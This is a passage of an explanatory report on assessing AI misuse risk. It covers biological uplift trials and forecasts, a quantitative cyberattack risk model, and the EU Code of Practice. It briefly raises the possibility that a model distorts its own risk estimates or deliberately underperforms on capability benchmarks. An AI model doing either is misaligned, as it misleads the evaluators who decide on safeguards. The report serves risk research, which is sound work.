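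## Biological misuse: a named hazard with a disputed likelihood

Somebody might use a language model to help make a biological weapon. Unlike the hazard in the GPT-4o update, which was missing from the worksheet, this one was on developers' lists for years before they had good evidence about it. By 2023, AI companies were promising governments that they would test their models' biological skills (Righetti, 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, called the studies available at the time nascent and often speculative. The studies have improved since then, but forecasters' estimates of the likelihood still differ more than a hundredfold.

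The row on biological misuse is also vague about which attacks it covers. Righetti analyses only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and says that anthrax attacks and state weapons programmes need separate analysis. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies such risks, makes a similar point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*: "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Some of the disagreement about likelihood may therefore come from people imagining different attackers.

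### From test scores to laboratory work

A model that can answer hard questions about viruses raises the risk of an epidemic only if somebody who wants to hurt people gets the right answers from it, does the laboratory work successfully, and gets past the police and other defences. Each kind of evidence covers some of these steps.

Some tests measure what a model knows. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the American non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. But OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored below experts on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, with 43.8% against their 54%.

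Uplift studies measure what people can do with the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as the change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. To measure this change, researchers need a comparison group that works without the AI, usually with only internet access.

The cheapest uplift studies are done entirely on computers. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).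 Novices with models scored 28% on the virology test, higher than the experts but only about half the score of the latest models working alone. The novices used older models, which may explain some of that gap, but they also did worse than the models they were using.

Models can help experts too. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans on paper. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable. None of these studies shows whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

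### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. For the second group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results.

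Participants had five tasks that together model how biologists build a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

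Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The language model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

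After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the low completion numbers, it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

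### Why the trial settles so little

The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence of tasks. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group would complete the core tasks. The actual success rates were so low that two more successes in the language model group would have put it ahead. If the models had doubled the odds of success, we would expect nine or ten completions in that group, and a trial this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. It would have detected a tripling of the odds 73% of the time.

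The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but it can't distinguish a doubling from no effect. A doubling would matter a great deal for a hazard this severe, because doubling the number of people capable of an attack could nearly double the risk.

There were other signs that the models helped. Participants with language models finished cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the language model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the 22 comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who completes one step is more likely to reach the next, so this result is less conclusive than it sounds. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

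The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and could learn to use the models better. About 40% of the language model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

Researchers at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) focuses on a choice participants made at a computer before some of the manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. By the new count, only 29 had used a combination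 of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so we can't assume that the others would have done as well with better advice.

Many of the wrong choices followed wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, but nobody has yet tested this by repeating the trial with newer models.

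The trial is also used as evidence in a debate about tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues found some support for this, as more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle to the harder work.

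### Forecasts of an epidemic

No experiment can cover the last part of the path, from a capable person to an epidemic, so researchers ask specialists to estimate it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various developments would change that probability.

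| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards and DNA suppliers must by law screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If half of non-experts could make influenza virus, that would be far more alarming than a high test score, yet it has the lower estimate. The difference is small and may come from using medians, but it suggests that we shouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

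The baseline also depends on how likely respondents thought each development was. A forecaster's baseline is an average over futures where AI matches the virologists and futures where it doesn't. If the risk is 1.5% in the first kind of future, a baseline of 0.3% is possible only if that kind has a probability of at most 20%, because the risk in the second kind can't be below zero. This fits the survey, in which most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so someone who took both answers literally would then have raised the estimate to about 1.5%.

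A later survey found no such jump. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* before the results of the laboratory trial came out. The median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different and the question also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Respondents in the first survey may have pictured an AI that was more capable in every way, whereas the real model that later passed the test did not seem that dangerous.

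Estimates varied widely around the median. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the annual risk at 0.005% or less (at most once in 20,000 years), and another quarter put it at 1% or more (at least once a century). Experience won't settle this disagreement soon, because by the zero-event bound it would take about 300 years without such an outbreak to be 95% confident that the annual risk is below 1%. The question also covered laboratory leaks, so some of the disagreement may be about accidents unrelated to AI.

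Parry and colleagues could at least check one set of forecasts, because respondents also predicted the trial's results:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions, though there were only 17 of them. When 65 respondents answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts by then, so some may have followed the group.

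Respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with newer models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them, and put the outbreak risk in that case at 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles too.

Better elicitation might narrow the range, but few people know both AI and biological weapons well, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues report interest in using language models to simulate experts, and some early work found that the simulated estimates correlate well with human ones. Simulation would save money, but it's unclear which experts the models should imitate when the experts' estimates differ by a factor of two hundred.

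### Deciding without a probability

A developer with a finished model can't wait for forecasters to agree, so it tests whether the model might have reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to give novices significant help in making a known biological weapon. The tests work best for ruling danger out. If a model does badly on basic virology questions even after testers have tried hard to get good answers, it probably can't guide a novice through the work. But a good score doesn't show whether a novice could succeed with the model's help.

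Biology tests could rule out danger while models did worse than experts. By 2025 models were beating experts on most of these tests, so the tests could no longer do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they couldn't exclude the possibility that their models would help people with little scientific training, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it had applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI said the same in its July system card for ChatGPT agent, and applied the same reasoning to the hacking skills of GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026.

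The main argument for this practice is that evidence arrives too late. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published reflections by someone who helped run the laboratory trial. Setting it up took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Filters that block dangerous questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that started only after a trial had found danger would have no filters in the meantime. Companies that start earlier can also reduce how many harmless scientific questions their filters block.

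The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. A company could release models between trials and tighten their safeguards if a later trial went badly. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

Large uplift studies before release are possible, at least in some form. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) drew on 527 usable red teams of non-specialists to compare an unreleased model with internet access. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with three experimental groups for each and an average of about 44 teams per group. That would be too few to measure success rates as low as those in Hong and colleagues' trial.

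The main argument against capability thresholds is that they omit most of what determines the risk. Righetti's estimate also accounts for how many people would try to make a virus, how many of them would be stopped, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He estimates that if AI gave enough people the necessary laboratory and planning skills, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). The two ranges overlap considerably.

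Intent is probably the most important factor that tests of a model omit. Biological attacks are very rare, and Transformer notes that people with the motive seldom have the skill. A model that supplies the skill could be very dangerous if a lack of it has been stopping them, but it adds much less risk if hardly anybody wants to start an epidemic. Testing the model can't show which is the case.

"Cannot rule out" is also an easy standard to meet. A company with poor tests can't rule much out, even for a fairly harmless model, and a trial as inconclusive as the one in 2025 wouldn't change that conclusion. The phrase also doesn't indicate how strong the safeguards should be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the two measures in the last row of the table removed about 90% of the added risk, but one of them is a law covering DNA suppliers, which an AI company can't enact. Acting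 on suspicion makes sense for filters that a company can later relax, but suspicion is a weaker basis for decisions with larger downsides, such as withholding a useful model from scientists indefinitely.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Every uplift figure depends on what the model is compared with. Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to what people could already do without it. If similar models are already on sale, a company can argue that its own adds very little, because an attacker could use one of the others. This argument is reasonable for a single release, since withholding the model would hardly reduce the danger.

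The trouble comes when every company reasons this way and the comparison is always with the latest models. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 novices could complete some dangerous task with the internet alone, and that each new model raises the number by 20% over the best one already available:

| Best tool available | Novices who succeed, per 1,000 | Increase over previous tool | Increase over internet alone |
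|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 50 | | |
| First model | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| Second model | 72 | 20% | 44% |
| Fourth model | 104 | 20% | 107% |
| Sixth model | 149 | 20% | 199% |

Each of the six companies could truthfully report a modest marginal risk, even though the number of capable novices would have tripled. The order of release would also affect who gets the blame. If the sixth model had come first, its developer would have had to report the whole increase.

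A developer can keep the total visible by comparing its model with both the best tools already available and a fixed reference, such as the internet without AI. Hong and colleagues used a fixed reference. This will become harder to maintain, because search engines now put AI answers above their results and fewer people remember how to work without AI. Four people in the study's internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, despite the rules. The fixed comparison would show that the total had risen, but no single company could reverse the rise by withholding its next model. Reversing it would take measures that apply to everyone, such as screening DNA orders or requiring safeguards on all models above a certain capability.

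## Cyberattacks aided by AI: a risk model with numbers

Cyberattacks are far more common than attacks meant to start an epidemic, which have almost no precedents for researchers to count. Police forces, security companies and journalists publish figures on how often cyberattacks happen and what they cost. In December 2025 a group led by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, used such figures to estimate yearly harm in dollars, rather than only assessing whether AI had reached a capability threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The method is a form of probabilistic risk assessment that models the steps of an attack instead of the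 failures that lead to a reactor accident.

### Six steps to a yearly sum

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who have no useful AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks, that indicate how capable an AI is.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given benchmark result.
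6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly harm, with its uncertainty.

A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a method. The researchers classified attackers on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). Combining these levels with standard lists of targets and methods would give 560 scenarios, which the researchers cut to nine. These include phishing (sending deceptive messages to trick people) by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a state.

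The formula for each scenario has four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Here is an invented example:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million | 1 |
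| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 |

No factor doubles, but together they raise the harm to 3.6 times its former level. Someone who tested only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would find a 1.6-fold increase and miss the rest. The other factors can matter in practice. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic's investigators found in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. Without AI, this person might not have been one of the attackers.

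The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. An attacker might have a 25% chance of getting into a network, then a 50% chance of running malicious code there, a 50% chance of spreading to other machines and an 80% chance of encrypting the files. Multiplying these gives the 0.05 in the table. If AI raises only the first probability, from 25% to 40%, the probability of success rises to 0.08.

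Murray and colleagues took the steps in their model from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. They left out any tactic whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. The model allows for attackers who can try two ways in. If a deceptive email works 20% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 10% of the time, an attacker who tries both independently gets in 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1). Each step either succeeds or fails, so the model can't represent an attacker who gets in but leaves a trace that makes the later steps harder.

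An expert in the relevant field reviewed each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The researchers used two benchmarks to measure the AI's capability. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, with difficulty roughly measured by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for reporting flaws. It has no good measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in several ways and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

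The researchers picked about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to get into the network if it had full access to an AI and that task was the hardest the AI could solve. An expert might answer 25% with no useful AI, 30% if the AI can solve the second task and 40% if it can solve the fourth. When a new model comes out, analysts can test which tasks it solves and look up the probability without asking the experts again.

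Nobody has measured the link between solving a competition task and breaking into a company, so estimates of it rest on experts' judgement. The researchers therefore used a structured procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi technique. For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

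Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors with five tasks each, so a full set would be 50 estimates per expert in each round. To save effort, the researchers left out any factor whose baseline probability was at least 85%. A single scenario can still take experts up to a month of part-time work.

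The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about attackers and damage also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should probably report a wide range, so the researchers measured the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range. It averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, which suggests that some experts were much too confident or not confident enough. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task.

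### Carrying the uncertainty through the formula

The simplest way to combine the estimates would be to multiply the best guesses, but that can give a misleading answer. Suppose an expert's best guess is 50 attackers, but the number could be anything from 20 to 300. The researchers fit a curve called a PERT distribution to such answers. Its average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6,

which here gives (20 + 200 + 300) / 6, or about 87. The average is well above the best guess because the number could be far higher but not much lower. (For simplicity, this treats the expert's limits as the ends of the curve.) For probabilities, the researchers use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1.

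They then run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the yearly harm is.

Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert changes the estimate. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 12% chance of success, and another expects 50 attackers with a 4% chance. With six attempts per attacker and $2 million per success, the first expects $144 million a year and the second $24 million, for an average of $84 million. Averaging the factors first would give 75 attackers and an 8% chance, which produces the $72 million in the table.

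The resulting range covers uncertainty about the *average* yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. An average of $72 million could mean about that much every year, or $720 million once every ten years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when rare disasters cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

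### Language models as substitute experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the nine experts. They gave it five personas, such as a leader of teams that simulate attacks on large companies, and averaged or sampled across the answers. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Human experts and a language model both produced estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower, so the two estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

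The language model was also less consistent. It sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it was told that this AI could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts' totals never showed this pattern, perhaps because the experts saw all the tasks side by side.

Nobody knows which group's estimates are closer to the truth, because there is no record of real attacks to check them against. Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also somewhat circular. In their report on a 2026 workshop about these methods, Jackson and colleagues warn that a more capable model might recognise what its estimates are for and distort them. They see this as a reason to check the estimates against human judgement rather than abandon the method.

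### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. The reasons the language model generated for this increase included AI's skill at writing personalised emails and collecting information about victims. An AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise the harm considerably further.

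The researchers chose scenarios where they expected AI to help, so we can infer little from the result of seven out of nine about the other 551 combinations.

The two exceptions, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, are also doubtful. Their estimated harm fell when attackers got AI, partly because the language model predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly as an artefact of the curves. Suppose the baseline is the lopsided estimate above, with a best guess of 50 attackers and an average of 87. The language model then raises the best guess to 55 but gives a narrow range of 40 to 70. The new average is 55, so the expected harm falls by more than a third even though the best guess for the number of attackers rose. Murray and colleagues noticed this problem themselves.

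The espionage result also looks odd in light of a real case. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against technology companies and government agencies. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly hinders such attackers, though it doesn't refute the estimate, since the group might have done as much damage with human hackers.

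The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, to calculate how much each of the four factors contributed to the changes. When the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its ratio. In the invented example, the higher probability of success accounts for about 37% of the increase (log 1.6 / log 3.6), and the extra attackers and extra attempts each account for a little under a third.

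No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts was never the main driver, because the language model predicted that attackers would run into limits such as the risk of arrest. The most influential steps of an attack were getting in, running code, gaining higher privileges, spreading through the network and doing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios.

Murray and colleagues also compared small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims. For ransomware it mostly didn't, since the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. For infrastructure the results were mixed, because the number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones, but successful attacks rose less.

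The ranges around these results are wide, and in almost every scenario they get wider as the AI gets more capable. In the human experts' ransomware estimates, the average increase is higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, because a minority of very high values pulls it up. The average alone therefore gives a poor idea of what most of the simulations produced. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and regard them as a starting point for criticism.

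### Estimating whether a threshold has been crossed

A company deciding on a release may only need to know whether the risk has passed the limit it set, not the size of the risk in dollars. Even that is hard to tell for most companies, according to Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, because their limits use undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". By contrast, the AI company Magic set its limit at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI suggested a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks in an early version of its framework, but later removed that figure.

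The Berkeley researchers propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a threshold has been crossed. This is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain, such as the quality of an AI's phishing messages, and arrows show which nodes influence which. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

A network with two nodes shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. If it does, the chance that losses will exceed an agreed limit is 40%. Otherwise, it is 5%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%. Now suppose the model passes a test that 90% of expert-level models and 20% of weaker ones would pass. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model is expert-level rises from 30% to 66%, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 28%.

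Analysts can also use the same network to work backwards from outcomes to causes. If losses had exceeded the limit before anybody ran the test, the chance that the model was at expert level would be 77% (0.12 / 0.155). Analysts can also change one node at a time to see which affects the result most. This might show that better email filters would help more than restricting the model.

The SaferAI models by Murray and colleagues also represent scenarios as Bayesian networks, but most follow one attack from start to finish and end with a loss in money. The Berkeley network is meant to cover the wider situation, including defences, which the SaferAI models hold fixed. The Berkeley network suits a company that has to decide whether to act, while the SaferAI method is better for finding which step of an attack deserves attention.

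In the Berkeley approach, a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, unless analysts simplify it. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it doesn't easily represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Engineers have used such networks where accidents are rare, for example to study how a fire in one part of a chemical plant might spread. But although a network can combine weak evidence consistently, it can't make that evidence stronger.

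Even a perfect network wouldn't determine where the limit should be. The Berkeley researchers call that a question for society rather than statistics, particularly because most of the people the attacks would harm are not the ones who decide.

### Factors that move together

Researchers behind both methods discussed the methods' weaknesses with other specialists at the 22-person workshop. One worry was independence, which had also been a problem for the reactor's protection layers.

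The model multiplies estimates along the steps of an attack. It allows for some of the connection between steps, because experts estimate each step for a given level of AI capability and assume that the previous step succeeded. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time also helps. The model still misses connections between the uncertainties in each expert's own answers. An expert who isn't sure how useful AI will be should expect more attackers in the cases where attacks succeed more often, but the simulation draws the number of attackers and the chance of success separately.

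Murray and colleagues would like to remedy this by modeling the connections between factors, but five factors have ten pairs that might be connected, and ten factors have 45. Experts would have to estimate how strongly each pair is related, with even less data than they have for the factors themselves. Jackson and colleagues note that modeling the connections can add more uncertainty than it removes.

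If testers failed to bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately did badly, the benchmark results would be too low and every scenario would understate the risk. Murray and colleagues did not include this possibility, but they expect that it would outweigh every other uncertainty if they did.

### Benchmarks and baselines that go out of date

The researchers wanted benchmarks that the best models were still far from completing. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of Cybench, and OpenAI's Codex could solve 12.5% of BountyBench. Once models can solve every task, the method gives the same result for all of them, however much they differ. Researchers can switch to a harder benchmark, but they have to ask the experts everything again.

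The October 2025 results are a poor guide to current models. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's cyber thresholds in early 2026, and by August eWeek was reporting that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level. One example of that level in OpenAI's framework is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI used different tests, so its results can't be converted into scores on the two benchmarks. But anyone using the SaferAI estimates today should probably use the figures for an AI that solves every task, and even those may be too low.

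The benchmarks were never a good fit for some factors. Neither tests whether an AI can deceive people, which is central to phishing, the scenario with the biggest increase. The researchers assumed that an AI that is better at hacking tasks will also be better at other parts of an attack. That is often true, but a model could write a convincing email long before it could exploit a difficult software flaw.

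This also makes the baseline questionable. It is supposed to describe attackers who get no real help from AI, but the researchers took most of its figures from the previous two or three years. They point out in defence that GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. That seems reasonable for sabotaging a power station, but it is a much weaker defence for phishing, because some of the emails in the baseline may already have come from a chatbot. If so, the baseline is too high and the calculated increase is too small.

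The problem will get worse as attackers use AI routinely, and incident reports seldom record whether an attacker used it. The workshop participants thought that researchers might eventually have to recruit people to attempt the tasks with and without AI, as in the biology trials. Such trials would work for amateurs, but no one can run them with a state's best hackers.

Other baseline data can also be biased. Victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers don't publish their failures. The Berkeley researchers add that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing because they sell protection against them.

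### Are numbers this uncertain worth having?

Some workshop participants doubted that such poor data justified detailed models. A model with many factors can look more accurate than a simple one while depending on more guesses. Stirling makes a similar objection to assessing risk without strong knowledge of the probabilities.

Murray and colleagues reply that a number is much easier to show wrong than a phrase such as "significant uplift". If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, somebody will have to find out why. Numbers also show exactly where two experts disagree. One might expect twice as many attackers and the other a higher chance of success. They might never discover this difference if both called the risk "high".

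That reply supports doing the research more convincingly than it supports relying on the results. Checking a forecast takes time, and it's difficult when AI capabilities, defences and criminals' habits are all changing at the same time. The researchers hope to make predictions before controlled trials and compare them with the outcomes, which would test at least parts of the model.

Comparing two defences requires much less accuracy than estimating total harm. In the invented example, a defence that halves an attack's chance of success also halves the expected harm, whether there are 50 attackers or 500. Analysts can therefore compare two defences fairly well even if they are badly wrong about the number of attackers. But they need a roughly correct estimate of total harm to say whether either defence is worth its price, or whether the harm is below a legal limit. The workshop report recommends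 running several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and giving more weight to conclusions that most of the models share.

In a companion paper on the role of risk modelling, Touzet and colleagues suggest requiring developers to guarantee that certain unacceptable events can't happen and to use probabilities for everything else. This avoids arguing over how likely a catastrophe is. But a guarantee is hard to give for a neural network, because its developers can usually offer only test results.

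### The attacks outside the calculation

All these calculations start from a chosen set of scenarios. Murray and colleagues preferred attacks that were already common, dropped unrealistic combinations and merged similar ones. They justify preferring common attacks by arguing that new kinds will probably make up only a small part of the risk over the following year. That may be true of the number of attacks, but a new kind could still cause a large share of the damage.

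Adding up the nine results wouldn't give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because each scenario is narrow. The workshop participants thought many current methods produce only lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that a model is safe enough to release.

The method also fails for attacks that hardly anyone attempts today. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline has no such attackers, so the expected harm is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any factor. Experts would have to guess the number of attackers instead of judging how much AI would increase it, which they could at least try because somebody has described the attack. For an attack that nobody has imagined, such as one by an AI agent using methods no human has tried, Murray and colleagues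 say that analysts would need a different approach.

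## The EU Code of Practice: identification and analysis as separate duties

The SaferAI models leave out any attack that nobody has described, so it matters whether companies have to look for new scenarios. The EU's AI Act makes companies that build the most advanced AI models do this, by requiring them to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes how they can meet this requirement. Its Safety and Security chapter has one commitment for risk identification (Commitment 2) and another for risk analysis (Commitment 3).

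### Who the chapter applies to

Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products that other companies build on these models. The legal category covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

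Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, explains that signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach of the Act.

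OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

### Commitment 2: making the list

A signatory first lists the risks that its model could cause and that could be systemic. It considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on about a dozen examples in the chapter, which range from major accidents to public mental health and the concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk on the list and keeps the systemic ones.

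Whatever the result, the company must also include four specified risks:

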